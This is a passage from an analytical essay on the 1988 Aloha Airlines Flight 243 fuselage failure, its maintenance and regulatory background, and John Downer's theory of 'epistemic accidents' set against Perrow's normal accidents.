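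### The reports from 1970 to 1987

Operators found the problem with the joints within three years of the 737's certification in December 1967. The dates below come from the FAA, the NTSB and Hashmi.

| Date | What people found | What Boeing or the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Corrosion in lap joints | Boeing advised airlines to seal the joints, which worked only partly |
| 1972 | Continuing trouble with the bonds | Boeing introduced a thicker joint without the glue from aircraft 292 onwards, and advised airlines to inspect the older joints for corrosion |
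| 1974 | Tear straps coming loose from the skin | Boeing advised airlines to look for fatigue cracks too, though none had yet appeared in service |
| 1984 | Fatigue cracks in a loose lap joint, reported by Aloha | Boeing left its advice unchanged |
| April 1987 | Several more cases at a foreign airline | In August Boeing issued an alert that covered all the lap joints |
| October 1987 | Multiple site cracking in the rear section of a 737 under test | At about the same time, the FAA ordered inspections of the two S-4 joints only |

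Boeing advised airlines through service bulletins, which they did not have to follow unless the FAA made them mandatory with an airworthiness directive. The plainest early warning came in the 1974 revision, which told airlines that long operation with loose bonds would lead to fatigue cracks. Boeing made this correct prediction ten years before anyone reported a crack, but the revision did not warn that the cracks could join and make the tear straps ineffective. According to the FAA, the industry widely knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand the implications.

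The loose straps deserved particular attention because the straps were the defence against cracks in the joints. *Boeing 737 Fuselage Structural Integrity Program* (1989) describes early 737s in which the same cold process bonded both the lap joints and the inner reinforcing sheets, but according to Hashmi, a hot process bonded the inner sheets in the panels around the failed part of N73711. With either process, a strap that had come away from the skin could not be relied on to redirect a crack.

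A 1978 rule change introduced a requirement called damage tolerance, which meant engineers had to calculate how cracks would grow and arrange inspections to find them in time. The FAA then had manufacturers draw up special inspection programmes for older designs, which gave them an opportunity in the 1980s to look at the fuselage skin again. The programme for the 737 was due by November 1985. Boeing divided the structure into parts that needed special inspections and parts whose failure would be obvious without them. It put the thin fuselage skin in the second group, called "damage obvious or malfunction evident", because it expected a crack there to produce a flap and a loss of pressure that nobody could miss. The belief in flapping, at first a reason to think that a missed crack would not be fatal, had become a reason not to look for cracks. The NTSB pointed out that other manufacturers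 used different criteria and included the fuselage skin in their programmes.

The FAA's October 1987 directive was narrower than Boeing's alert. Boeing had advised airlines to inspect the joints at S-4, S-10, S-14 and several stringers lower down. The FAA ordered inspections only at S-4, on both sides, although cracks had also been found at S-10 and S-14 on the right side of aircraft in service. An FAA employee later testified that the S-4 joints were the most likely to crack, according to the available statistics, and that the agency had also considered how much work the inspections would take. The joint at S-10L failed six months later. The NTSB believed that an order to inspect every lap joint might have made the accident less likely, though this would have depended on airlines carrying out the inspections well.

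### Aloha's aircraft and their maintenance

Aloha had unusual reasons to worry about its joints. Its 737s flew short hops in salty air and accumulated flights faster than any other operator's. It was the first airline to report fatigue cracks in a loose joint, and it had once found a 7.5-inch crack in joint S-10L of another of its 737s. The FAA had warned in its 1973 notes that aircraft in marine environments were especially prone to corrosion, which could eventually cause structural failure if left unchecked. In a revision the following year, it advised new operators of the 737 to adjust their maintenance for conditions such as shorter flights. This guidance was general and did not mention the lap joints.

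Boeing recommended a major structural inspection, the D check, every 20,000 flying hours, and Aloha did one every 15,000. But fatigue in a pressurised cabin depends on the number of flights, and Aloha's aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed. So even with the shorter interval, they made about one and a half times as many flights between inspections as Boeing had expected. The FAA had approved Aloha's schedule.

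Aloha also took eight years to complete a D check, the upper end of the six to eight years assumed in Boeing's planning document. The airline divided the work into 52 packages and did parts of it overnight, when the staff knew that the aircraft had to fly again in the morning. The usual practice was to keep an aircraft in the hangar for several weeks and examine all of it. The NTSB concluded that nobody could judge the overall condition of an aircraft when the work was split into so many packages.

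Later figures from Boeing show how much the inspection interval mattered. Maclin estimated from tests that, at 3,000 flights a year, small cracks in a well-bonded 737 joint would take about 12 years to grow from a detectable size until they joined. Service experience with a fully loose joint reduced the estimate to six years, or 18,000 flights. N73711 averaged about 4,700 flights a year, so its cracks could have gone from detectable to joined in roughly four years, half of Aloha's inspection cycle. Maclin thought six years was "ample time for detection", but that assumed the airline would inspect the right place in that time.

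The inspectors had little training for the work. According to Aloha's records, one inspector who worked on the S-4R joint had two hours of formal instruction in techniques such as eddy current testing, which uses induced electric currents to reveal small cracks. The colleague who trained this inspector on the job had attended only that same session. Another inspector, who did the first inspection of N73711 under the FAA's directive, could not explain to investigators what signs of corrosion to look for.

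Aloha had inspected and repaired the S-4R joint in response to the directive, but after the accident, investigators could see cracks up to 0.27 inches long growing from its top row of rivets. Analysis showed that eddy current testing would have detected these cracks at the time of the inspection. The airline's records did not show whether its staff had done the test badly or not at all. Laboratory work showed that the test could reliably find only cracks longer than 0.08 inches, twice the length that Boeing had claimed. The cracks in S-4R are strong evidence that Aloha's inspections were poor, but weaker evidence about S-10L, where the directive required no inspection and most of the relevant metal was lost at sea.

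Investigators found the rest of the fleet in a similar state, with bulging skin, missing or distorted rivets and flaking paint along the lap joints of almost every aircraft. Staff had often noticed corrosion and put off repairs without recording why. The NTSB wrote that pilots and mechanics had come to accept the signs of corrosion as a normal operating condition, which closely resembles what Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance. Aloha scrapped two of its other 737s because they were not worth repairing.

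Boeing had seen much of this in November 1987, when its team examined Aloha's aircraft at the airline's request. The team told Aloha that the planes with the most flights were deteriorating and that the airline needed a structural engineer immediately. Boeing preferred to discuss the findings only with Aloha, and the FAA inspector responsible for the airline did not get to see them. The FAA sent its own team a month later, but that team looked mainly at manuals and records, and none of its findings concerned the structure of the aircraft. The local inspector was also responsible for nine other operators and seven repair stations.

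A passenger boarding Flight 243 noticed a crack along the S-10L joint but told nobody until after the accident. The flight crew had not inspected the outside of the aircraft between flights that day because the airline did not require it.

Aloha objected to being portrayed as exceptionally careless. According to Downer, it protested that the aircraft complied with all the relevant FAA requirements and that its maintenance was not unusual. The directive's narrow scope lends some support to the first point, and the FAA received reports of cracks throughout the 737 fleet once other airlines began looking. But the evidence from S-4R raises doubts about whether Aloha had properly carried out even the inspections the FAA ordered. Widespread cracking also does not show that other airlines would have let it progress as far.

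### How the fuselage came apart

Searchers never found the missing roof, and the part of the aircraft that landed did not include the place where the failure began. Investigators had to infer the sequence from cracks in the remaining metal, the condition of Aloha's other aircraft and the history of the design. The NTSB concluded that the failure most probably started in joint S-10L near body station 440, a position measured in inches along the fuselage from near the nose. Many small cracks along the joint quickly linked up. The tear straps could not redirect the tear because too many holes had cracks, too much of the straps had come loose, or both. The upper part of the fuselage then ripped free.

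Later experiments support this explanation without proving it. In 1989 and 1990 Boeing built large rigs to test curved panels under realistic pressure. A 737 lap joint with a long crack but no other damage opened safely in a flap. When engineers made small saw cuts at the neighbouring rivet holes to imitate multiple site damage, the joint held a crack of about 20 inches at normal pressure, but then failed suddenly instead of flapping. Tests on flat panels showed that cracks shorter than 0.03 inches at every hole could greatly weaken a joint that already had a long crack. Such cracks are well below the size inspectors could reliably find.

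In a test with a different result, Boeing took the rear fuselage of a retired 737 that had made 59,000 flights and kept cycling its pressure until natural cracks joined. The fuselage flapped safely across two bays, despite multiple site damage in both. Maclin suggested that the saw cuts in the other tests may have been unrealistically severe. However, the retired fuselage had made far fewer flights in service than N73711, and fatigue varies so much that one specimen cannot represent the worst case. Together, the tests show that multiple site damage can stop the straps from working but does not always do so.

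In 2001, the journalist Gary Stoller reported a disputed alternative explanation from Matt Austin, a mechanical engineer and former boiler inspector who had flown on N73711 a week before the accident. Austin agreed that fatigue had weakened the fuselage and thought that the tear straps had worked at first. In his account, a flap about ten inches square opened near body station 500, five feet behind the NTSB's starting point, and the escaping air carried Lansing into the hole. Her body briefly blocked the flow, and the sudden stop produced a surge of pressure, known to boiler engineers as a fluid hammer, that tore the cabin apart. Austin based the location on marks on the outside of the fuselage, which he took to be the print of her head.

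The NTSB's chairman, James Hall, accepted that a fluid hammer could be devastating but rejected the claim about Lansing, and the board did not reopen the case. Brian Richardson, who had led the NTSB group studying the break-up, stood by the official conclusion because he did not think the hole had stayed small long enough for anything to block it. But he had always assumed that the failure began near the place Austin named, and he said that Austin "may well have nailed the cause". Boeing replied that computer simulations in 1965 had shown that plugging a 40-inch hole would only make the pressure last longer. The FAA told Austin that it intended to study the idea, then said it lacked the money.

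The hypothesis therefore remains untested, and the metal that might settle the question is on the seabed. Even if the hypothesis is correct, much of the official account would still be true. Both explanations begin with fatigue cracks in poorly bonded skin, and in both the assumption of a safe decompression was wrong. They differ over whether the cracks caused the straps to fail or the straps worked as intended and produced a hole that something then blocked.

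### The official cause and the rules that followed

The NTSB placed the main responsibility on the airline. According to the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect significant loosening of the bonds and fatigue damage, which led to the failure of S-10L. It named four contributing factors:

- Aloha's managers did not supervise its maintenance staff properly.
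- The FAA did not properly evaluate Aloha's maintenance programme or assess the weaknesses in its inspections and quality control.
- The FAA's 1987 directive did not require inspection of all the lap joints that Boeing had listed.
- Boeing did not produce, and the FAA did not require, a complete and permanent repair after the early problems with the glued joints came to light.

All of these findings concern things people could have done differently with the information they had. They do not include the mistaken belief about flapping, which the NTSB discussed at length elsewhere. In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB wrote that the damage had been undetected but "technically detectable", and that the accident showed such damage could prevent the controlled decompression. Whether the accident counts as a failure of maintenance or of engineering knowledge depends largely on which of these two points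 one gives more weight.

The board asked the FAA to stop classifying fuselage skin as a part whose damage would be obvious. It also recommended that every new jet airliner model undergo a full-scale fatigue test to at least twice its expected service life, and that manufacturers use the results to identify structure prone to multiple site damage. Boeing had already tested the 737 section for that long without producing a crack. The board acknowledged that such a test could not replace inspections throughout an aircraft's life.

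The permanent repair for the old joints was to replace the top row of flush rivets with larger, protruding ones. The NTSB considered this effective but saw a new risk. An aircraft with a stronger top row would fly longer, which would give cracks time to develop in the lower rows, where the outer sheet would hide them. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to cut out and replace certain areas of the lap joints.

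Other rules applied to the whole industry. The FAA made corrosion control programmes compulsory and amended its design standard to require manufacturers of new aircraft to show, with full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread fatigue damage will not occur within the aircraft's design life. Widespread fatigue damage is cracking at so many places that the structure can no longer carry its required loads. The rule in CustomsMobile's *Repairs assessment for pressurized fuselages* bars airlines from flying the 737 and other older models beyond a set number of flights or 25 May 2001, whichever is later, unless they have approved guidelines for assessing repairs to the pressure cabin.

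Cracks of the same kind continued to appear while these rules were taking shape. In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines technician working nearby happened to notice two cracks in the lower skin of a Boeing 727. When mechanics took the joint apart, they found a crack 20 inches long, formed from small cracks at neighbouring fasteners. The aircraft had made 55,439 flights, fewer than the 60,000 for which Boeing had designed it. Boeing had added the area to its inspection document in 1993, but the FAA did not make the inspection compulsory until June 1998, and then gave airlines another year and 3,000 flights to begin. In 2010 the FAA issued a broader rule on widespread fatigue damage. Jalopnik's *What Is The Average Lifespan Of A Boeing Passenger Plane?* explains that the rule requires a published "limit of validity" for every transport model, a cap the manufacturer sets on its operating life.

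## Downer's argument of 2010 and 2011: a second kind of unavoidable accident

By Perrow's definitions, the loss of Flight 243's roof was a component failure accident. A single structure failed from a single well-known cause, metal fatigue, so somebody should have been able to prevent it. Downer agreed that it was a component failure but disagreed that somebody should have been able to prevent it. He introduced the epistemic accident in a discussion paper for the London School of Economics in March 2010 and summarised the idea that July in Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010). The full version appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology* as *737-Cabriolet* (2011).

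### The definition and the premises

In the discussion paper, Downer defines epistemic accidents as those that occur because a technological assumption proves wrong, even though people had "reasonable and logical reasons to hold that assumption" before the event, though not after it. If a designer guesses the strength of a bolt and guesses wrong, the resulting accident is not epistemic, because the designer had no good reason for the assumption. A false theory also doesn't cause an epistemic accident if the error never affects the machine. Newton's mechanics is false, for example, but Downer notes that it would have served engineers as well as Einstein's until at least the middle of the twentieth century, and that very few machines would expose the error even now.

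He spreads the argument over several sections of the paper. Set out in order, it has six steps:

1. Engineers who design, test or approve a dangerous machine have to rely on beliefs about how it will behave.
2. They support these beliefs with tests, calculations and experience, which depend on further assumptions, such as which conditions in service matter.
3. Nobody can check every assumption, so even a belief held for excellent reasons may be false.
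4. Before anything fails, a false belief of this kind need not look any different from a true one.
5. Some accidents happen because engineering beliefs are false.
6. Therefore some accidents happen although the people responsible had good reasons for their beliefs, and neither better organisation nor greater care can eliminate all of them.

Finitism provides the philosophical support for step 3. The short version in Risk & Regulation uses only steps 3 and 5 to argue that if some accidents result from mistaken engineering beliefs, and nobody can be certain of a belief, then some accidents are unavoidable.

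The abstract of *737-Cabriolet* presents the argument as a challenge to "a realist epistemology" and bases the new category on a constructivist view of knowledge. Realists hold that the world is a certain way regardless of what anyone thinks. Constructivists emphasise how expert communities settle what counts as a fact. These labels make the argument sound more controversial than it has to be, because a realist who admits that good tests can mislead could accept all six steps. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer later made much the same claim in terms an engineer might use: even a rigorous assessment of a dangerous machine can contain undetectable errors, because tests and models have inherent limits.

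### Why a false belief can look like a true one

Engineers can follow every rule and still be wrong, because the rules include beliefs about what to measure, which can be mistaken. People naturally assume that a sufficiently thorough check would find the source of any mistake, such as a skipped test or a careless calculation. Downer connects this assumption with a picture of engineering as the application of formal rules to measurable facts. The historian Theodore Porter called this picture "the ideal of mechanical objectivity". In this picture, anyone who gets the facts wrong must have broken a rule.

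Boeing's engineers expected the skin to flap open safely whether an engine blade cut a slot in it or fatigue tore it. The belief about fatigue proved false on N73711, but by the 1970s neither belief had been contradicted in years of flying. Engineers also widely believed that a crack too small to detect at one inspection could not grow to 40 inches before the next. That is reasonable for a single crack growing gradually by itself, but not for multiple site damage.

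The belief about fatigue had weaker support, however, because it rested mainly on the test of one 707 fuselage, and an engineer who compared the evidence could have seen this. This does not refute Downer, who claims only that a true belief and a false one may look the same, and that no procedure will infallibly separate them. Fallible procedures can still catch many errors, and Downer says explicitly that some claims to knowledge are better than others.

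This part of the argument also revises Turner's account of warnings. Turner examined 85 disasters, according to Risk & Regulation. He knew that engineers work with simplified pictures of their machines, and he thought these simplifications hid the warning signs. Downer replies that there may be no warning signs to hide. Corrosion and slightly distorted rivets are alarming to someone who knows how small cracks can join, but they look like ordinary wear on an old aircraft to anyone else. Every working system has many such imperfections, and most don't lead to accidents. The reply is more convincing for Boeing's designers in the 1960s than for Aloha's inspectors in 1987, who had instructions to look for cracks.

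### Five differences from normal accidents

Downer explains the new category by comparing it with Perrow's. In his table, he describes both kinds of accident as "unforeseeable". The version below adds the reasons why each kind is unforeseeable.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody foresees it | There are too many possible combinations of small faults | A belief that seems sound is false |
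| Where it is more likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Whether the same accident will happen again | Unlikely | Likely, until someone finds the error |
| Effect on engineering theory | Rarely any | Reveals a mistake in it |
| What engineers can learn | Little, except that such coincidences happen | How to prevent the next one |

A normal accident can happen even when engineers understand every part of a system, because they may still miss the fatal combination of faults. An epistemic accident may involve only one thing that engineers mistakenly think they understand. In 2019 Downer attributed normal accidents to structure and probability, and epistemic accidents to the limits of knowledge. Computers could help prevent normal accidents by searching through far more combinations of faults than a person can, but a simulation based on a false belief about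 metal will repeat the mistake.

Innovation takes engineers beyond established theory and past experience. Downer's example is an aircraft panel made from a new composite, a material that combines others, such as carbon fibres and resin. The panel is neither complex nor tightly coupled, so Perrow's theory gives no reason to worry about it. But engineers have decades of research and service experience with aluminium, and much less with a new composite. Perrow had listed the "use of exotic new materials" among the reasons modern aircraft are safe. He and Downer could both be right, since a new material may remove a known weakness while introducing one that engineers have not yet discovered.

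Flight 243 is an awkward example of innovation, because aluminium was a familiar material and the 737 had been flying for two decades. The Comet, as the first passenger jet, fits much better. Downer says only that Flight 243 shows how experience can reveal surprises even in a well-established material. One way to reconcile the case with the rule is to treat age as a form of novelty, since the aircraft, N73711, had gone beyond nearly all previous experience of the design just by staying in service.

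Downer suggests that ten thousand reactors identical to the one at Three Mile Island could run for a thousand years without any of them failing in the same way. But a false belief about a design applies to every machine of that design. He argues that if Flight 243 had disappeared over the ocean and nobody had learned why, another old 737 would probably have failed soon afterwards. Two Comets broke up from the same cause within three months of each other.

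Two fleets can have the same average risk even though one of them almost always has a perfect record. Suppose each of 500 aircraft has an independent one-in-500 chance of a fatal coincidence of faults. On average one aircraft will be lost, and the chance of losing none is about 37 per cent. Suppose instead there is a one-in-500 chance that all the aircraft share a hidden weakness that will eventually destroy them all. The average loss is still one aircraft, but the chance of losing none is 99.8 per cent. In the remaining 0.2 per cent of cases, the whole fleet is lost unless someone finds the weakness in time.

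Downer's claim that normal accidents do not recur is partly a matter of definition. Perrow's examples included the repeated DC-10 cargo door failures, which Downer counts as epistemic accidents instead. This classification is consistent, but if analysts reclassify every normal accident that happens twice, no evidence could count against the claim.

Downer says that epistemic accidents, which arise from the limits of engineering knowledge, challenge "design paradigms", the shared theories through which engineers interpret a design. He borrows the term from the engineer Henry Petroski. After Flight 243, engineers reconsidered how fatigue cracks join and what tear straps can do. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island gave them no reason to change their ideas about valves, because everyone already knew that valves sometimes stick, which is why plants have warning lights and backups. The contrast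 is less sharp than it appears in the table, because designers also learned something about reactors, and not only about coincidences, from the misleading pockets of steam at Three Mile Island.

An epistemic accident exposes a particular error that would otherwise cause more accidents, so engineers can learn from it and change the design, the tests or the inspections. Downer calls this property "heuristic". It depends on investigators finding the cause, and on later machines being similar enough for the lesson to apply. In his 2019 account, Downer combined recurrence, the challenge to theory and the potential for learning into a single point about institutional learning, which is sensible because all three follow from the accident being caused by one specific mistake. He also added that once experts have identified an error, an accident that repeats it is no longer epistemic. If regulators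 had learned from the engineered soil bacterium that sterile soil was a poor test, and a later bacterium ruined the world's soils because they had used sterile soil again, that would be an ordinary failure.

### What the argument changes in Perrow's theory

Downer leaves Perrow's class of unavoidable system accidents almost unchanged but divides the class of component failures in two. Some component failures still result from bad work that somebody could have done better. Others result from beliefs that were well founded but false, and Downer counts these as unavoidable too. In 2019 he described his argument as complementing Perrow's theory rather than undermining it.

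Many accidents are still avoidable, including some that involve no engineering mistake. In Risk & Regulation, Downer gives the example of Aeroflot Flight 593, which crashed in Siberia in 1994 after the pilot let his 15-year-old son sit at the controls. Another is the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in Germany in 2002. An air traffic controller and the automatic collision-avoidance systems had given conflicting instructions, and the two crews had learned different rules about which to obey. In January 2024, another fuselage failure occurred when the panel filling an unused door opening broke away from an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes it to a simple and preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance.

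Perrow had also written about engineers' ignorance, but Downer argued in a footnote that Perrow was discussing known unknowns. Engineers who run a chemical process they only partly understand know that it may surprise them, so they can add instruments, widen the safety margins or keep people away. Downer was interested in errors in what engineers believe they already understand. He criticized Perrow's theory for missing the fact that "engineers do not understand the systems they do understand." Engineers take no specific precautions against these errors because they don't know the errors exist.

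The distinction is useful, but the same gap in knowledge can change category over time. The effect of multiple site damage on the tear straps was apparently an unknown unknown to Boeing in the 1960s and a known unknown by the 1980s. An analyst therefore has to specify whose knowledge counts, and at what date, before deciding which kind of ignorance caused an accident. Downer also does not explain how to classify an accident in which a reasonable mistake combines with other faults. In Perrow's chemical plant example, the false belief about gas pressure and temperature was only one of several causes.

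### Whether the conclusion follows

Downer acknowledges that knowledgeable readers may explain Flight 243 differently, and says the case is "illustrative more than evidential." He believes that logic alone supports the thesis, because epistemic accidents must exist if some accidents result from false beliefs and even the best knowledge is uncertain. He adds that proof that Flight 243 was not an epistemic accident would not refute the idea.

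The inference has a gap. Some fires start in faulty wiring, and even the best electrician's work may be faulty, but this does not show that any fire has started in the best electrician's work. Similarly, every false belief that has caused an accident might have been held carelessly. To show that epistemic accidents exist, Downer also needs the factual premise that at least one accident happened because of a false belief that people had good reason to hold. Philosophical arguments about the limits of testing cannot establish this, because they show only that such an accident is possible.

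The premise is still easy to believe. Suppose that a machine's safety depends on 1,000 independent assumptions, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is about 63 per cent. Most false assumptions do no harm, and engineers discover others in time, but they have built so many machines that it would be very surprising if no well-founded assumption had ever proved false and led to a death.

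Early failures from metal fatigue are better evidence for the missing premise than Flight 243. According to the discussion paper, engineers in the mid-nineteenth century found that machine parts that seemed sound were failing as they aged. They were researching metal fatigue by 1849, and by the 1870s they had carefully documented how various alloys failed, though the causes were still unclear. The first people to rely on such parts probably had no good reason to expect them to break. Flight 243, by contrast, happened after more than a century of research on fatigue and several specific reports of cracks in the 737. So the conclusion is very probably true, but it depends on evidence about past engineering as well as on logic.

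The strength of the conclusion also depends on what counts as a good reason for a mistaken belief. The discussion paper's outline describes the beliefs as "logical and well-founded", while in 2019 Downer required only "logically consistent grounds" for them. Taken literally, the second phrase sets a much lower standard, because a belief can be consistent with the evidence and still have little support. The category includes more accidents under the lower standard, but a more demanding engineer could have prevented many of them, so the claim that they were unavoidable is more plausible under the higher one.

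### What "unavoidable" means

Downer's conclusion could mean either that some epistemic accident is bound to happen or that nobody could have prevented any particular one. The philosopher David Makinson pointed out in 1965 that careful authors can have good reason to believe every statement in their books and also good reason to expect a mistake somewhere. Such an author could correct any one mistake once it was found, but cannot be sure of having found them all. An engineering company is in a similar position. De Havilland could have tested a fresh section of cabin, and Boeing could have tested a joint with bad glue, but neither company could have run every test that might have exposed an error.

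Downer's argument supports the claim that some accident of this kind will happen if people keep building new and dangerous machines, but it does not show that any particular accident was impossible to prevent. Downer nevertheless says that the Flight 243 accident was neither preventable nor foreseeable. That claim requires evidence about what Boeing, Aloha and the regulators could have found out, which the general argument cannot provide.

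An accident that nobody could foresee can still be avoidable. N73711 had outlived its design economic life, so a rule retiring every aircraft at that point would have prevented the accident even if everyone had still believed in safe flapping. Wide safety margins, evacuation plans and early retirement can protect people from dangers that nobody has identified. Perrow's most drastic remedy, not building the machine, would prevent both normal and epistemic accidents. Downer's arguments mostly concern foresight, and they are much weaker against precautions that do not require it.

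Downer does not say how often epistemic accidents occur. An event that is certain to happen eventually may happen every year or once in a million years. In the discussion paper, he writes that the existence of epistemic accidents does not mean "that all, or even many," accidents are of this kind, and that many accidents, perhaps most, result from organisational errors. But in Risk & Regulation he calls it "often an error" to regard component failures as avoidable in principle. The statements are compatible if "often" still means a minority of accidents, but he does not count cases to support either one. To do so, researchers would have to take a fair sample of accidents and judge how good the reasons for each false belief had been, without being influenced by knowledge of the outcome.

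Innovativeness might have served as a rough guide to the rate, but Downer concedes that there are few, if any, objective ways to quantify it. He replies that complexity and coupling have the same problem, and that policymakers find the idea of risk useful even though it is also ambiguous. This is a fair defence of using innovativeness as a reason for caution, but a less convincing one of the prediction that epistemic accidents are likelier in innovative systems. If an old design fails, an analyst can always find something new about its materials, surroundings or age. The prediction would be easier to test if someone rated the novelty of a set of machines in advance and then compared their accident records.

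### Blame

Downer anticipates that people who caused a disaster might excuse themselves by calling it an epistemic accident, which involves no error. He replies that some accidents really are less blameworthy than they look, but that others can still result from culpable mistakes. The two kinds are very difficult to tell apart because every epistemic accident seems predictable in hindsight, and he offers no simple rule for distinguishing them.

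He adds two observations to make the idea less alarming. One is that nobody punishes cancer researchers when later work overturns their ideas. The comparison is reasonable for honest mistakes, but the incentives differ. Other scientists can build their careers on showing that a theory of cancer is wrong, whereas a manufacturer may lose money by testing a profitable assumption too severely. The other observation is that normal accident theory raised the same problem, and people have continued to assign blame. That is some comfort to anyone who fears that sociologists will help guilty companies to escape, but it doesn't show that the right people are blamed. Downer reports that few if any sanctions followed Flight 243, even though the NTSB gave the airline's maintenance programme as the probable cause.

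The engineered soil bacterium makes a stronger case for blamelessness. If field trials had caused a disaster, the scientists would have followed the proper protocols and carried out every required test. In 2019 Downer found it difficult to imagine who would have been at fault. The obvious candidates are the officials who set the tests, who may be at fault even if the scientists are not. Downer himself says that the regulator's usual methods relied on assumptions better suited to chemicals than to living organisms, and somebody could have asked whether a test designed for substances that cannot reproduce was adequate for bacteria.

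Philosophers have studied this problem under the name of culpable ignorance. Rudy writes in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that ignorance usually excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views of when they are to blame. Volitionists hold that people are culpable only if they were aware that they ought to inform themselves better. Attributionists hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rudy rejects one prominent version of the volitionist view because it defines the control needed for responsibility too narrowly. He instead bases control on people's capacities, so people can be responsible for some things that they could have realised but did not.

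Volitionists and attributionists would both find it hard to blame Harper, the de Havilland engineer who misjudged the effect of preloading, unless they could show that he knew he should investigate further or cared too little about the danger.

The explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery in March 2005 is a harder case for the philosophers, though not for Downer. It killed 15 people and injured nearly 200. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes it in the same issue of Risk & Regulation as Downer's article. Operators overfilled a column until petrol escaped from the top of a tower and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. In the previous ten years, the same tower had produced six such clouds without an explosion. Staff investigated each release but never questioned the basic design. The refinery judged its safety largely by worker injuries, mostly slips and falls. BP had ordered a 25 per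 cent cut in operating costs six years before the explosion.

BP could not plausibly have called this an epistemic accident, because people inside the company knew about the danger. The refinery's process safety manager had co-written an article on the lessons of an earlier BP accident. But the chief executive did not know how the cuts had affected the refinery. According to Hopkins, colleagues thought he was unreceptive to bad news about safety, so nobody told him. A volitionist might excuse him if he never realised that he ought to ask. An attributionist would ask whether his reluctance to hear bad news reflected a lack of concern for the workers, and someone who shared Rudy's view would ask whether he could have recognised the problem.

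Companies will have a reason to avoid finding things out if ignorance is always an excuse, but if it never is, they will be punished for mistakes that no competent engineer would have caught, and engineers may become less willing to record their doubts. Courts can avoid part of this dilemma by making a manufacturer compensate victims whether or not it was at fault. Before punishing anyone, they would still need to judge how good the manufacturer's reasons were for the assumption that proved wrong. Downer's definition requires those reasons to be good, but it does not specify how much testing is enough or whether the company or its accusers must prove it.

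## Which accidents qualify: Aloha, Fukushima, Challenger and later cases

Applying Downer's definition to a real accident raises two questions. The first is whether the people responsible had good reason, given the evidence at the time, for the belief that proved false. The second is whether acting on warnings they already had would have prevented the accident anyway. An accident caused by a well-founded false belief fits the definition even if somebody ignored such a warning, but it was then avoidable. In 2019 Downer conceded that "any specific example of an Epistemic Accident will be contestable," and most of the candidates are contestable because there were warnings.

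### Aloha: known cracks and an unknown consequence

The NTSB believed that Aloha "had sufficient information" to set up a programme to find and repair damaged joints. This passage from the accident report, reproduced in *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988*, cites warnings that included Boeing's bulletins and the long crack on another of the airline's 737s. The Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering failures, is harsher, blaming Aloha for neglecting required maintenance and overlooking cracks that were long enough for passengers to see.

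Downer replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, and that engineers might have acted on the cracks "had they known to look and how to interpret what they found." It is hard to accept that they didn't know to look, because Boeing had told airlines where to look eight months before the accident, and its list included the joint that failed. Downer's point about interpretation is more persuasive, because people knew about the cracks without fully understanding what they implied.

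Someone who knew that a long row of small cracks could make the tear straps ineffective would have grounded the aircraft instead of treating a cracked joint as an expensive repair that risked, at worst, a frightening but safe loss of pressure. Mistaken trust in the straps helps to explain why Boeing left the fuselage skin out of its special inspection programme, and perhaps why the FAA felt able to order inspections of only two joints. It does not explain why Aloha's staff missed detectable cracks in one of those joints.

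The belief had also lost some of its support by 1988 because of two earlier accidents, both listed on the FAA's page on Flight 243. In August 1981 a Far Eastern Air Transport 737-200 lost pressure explosively and broke up over Taiwan because of extensive corrosion in its lower fuselage. Four years later the rear pressure bulkhead of a Japan Airlines 747 burst, and 520 of the 524 people aboard died. Undetected fatigue cracks from a bad repair had defeated the bulkhead's fail-safe design. Both accidents showed that hidden damage could make a Boeing pressure cabin fail much more violently than its designers intended. They did not show that the straps in the roof joints of a 737 would fail, since neither accident involved those joints.

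Flight 243 is a mixed case because the accident probably required both the false belief and the poor maintenance. If the straps had worked as expected, the same cracks would probably have opened a hole that the aircraft could easily survive. If Aloha had acted on known warnings and properly inspected all the joints on Boeing's list, its staff would probably have found the cracks and prevented the accident, and the weakness of the straps would have stayed hidden.

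Downer calls the example "illustrative more than evidential", so this verdict does not undermine his general argument, but the remark also limits how much the example can support it. Flight 243 shows how one false belief can shape a design, its tests and its inspections all at once, but it is a poor example of an accident that careful people could not have prevented.

### Southwest Flight 812 and how long the lesson lasted

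Downer wrote in March 2010 that there had never been another incident like Aloha because engineers had since changed their understanding of fatigue. On 1 April 2011, a lap joint ruptured on Southwest Airlines Flight 812, a Boeing 737-300, as it climbed through 34,000 feet. The NTSB (2013) found multiple site damage, as in the Aloha accident.

| | Aloha Flight 243 | Southwest Flight 812 |
|---|---|---|
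| Age of the aircraft | 19 years | 15 years |
| Flights made | 89,680 | 39,786 |
| Why the joint cracked early | Failed glue, corrosion and sharp-edged rivet holes | Badly drilled holes that the rivets did not fill |
| Where the cracks grew | Mainly the top row of rivets | The bottom row, in metal hidden under the upper sheet |
| Result | 18 feet of roof lost, one death | A flap 5 feet long and 8 inches wide, two minor injuries |

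Workers had replaced a roof panel while the aircraft was still in the factory. They misaligned the new panel with the one below, so most of the rivet holes in the bottom row were in the wrong place, and many ended up shaped like a figure 8. The fracture ran through 58 rivet holes, 54 of which had fatigue cracks. Investigators estimated the age of the worst crack by counting the fine lines that repeated loading leaves on the broken surface. It had been growing for about 38,261 flights, almost the whole life of the aircraft. Boeing had not kept the production records, so the NTSB could not establish which of two factories had done the work or why its inspectors had passed it.

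Boeing had redesigned this joint partly because the older ones cracked. FlightGlobal reported that the change, on aircraft delivered from 1993, was meant to eliminate a modification that earlier 737s required above 50,000 flights. Boeing expected some cracking in the new joints at around 60,000 flights. Scientific American's *What Causes an Airline Fuselage to Rupture Mid-Flight?* reported that airlines did not check the new joints extensively because engineers thought they were not susceptible to fatigue. Southwest's chief operating officer called the failure "a new and unknown issue."

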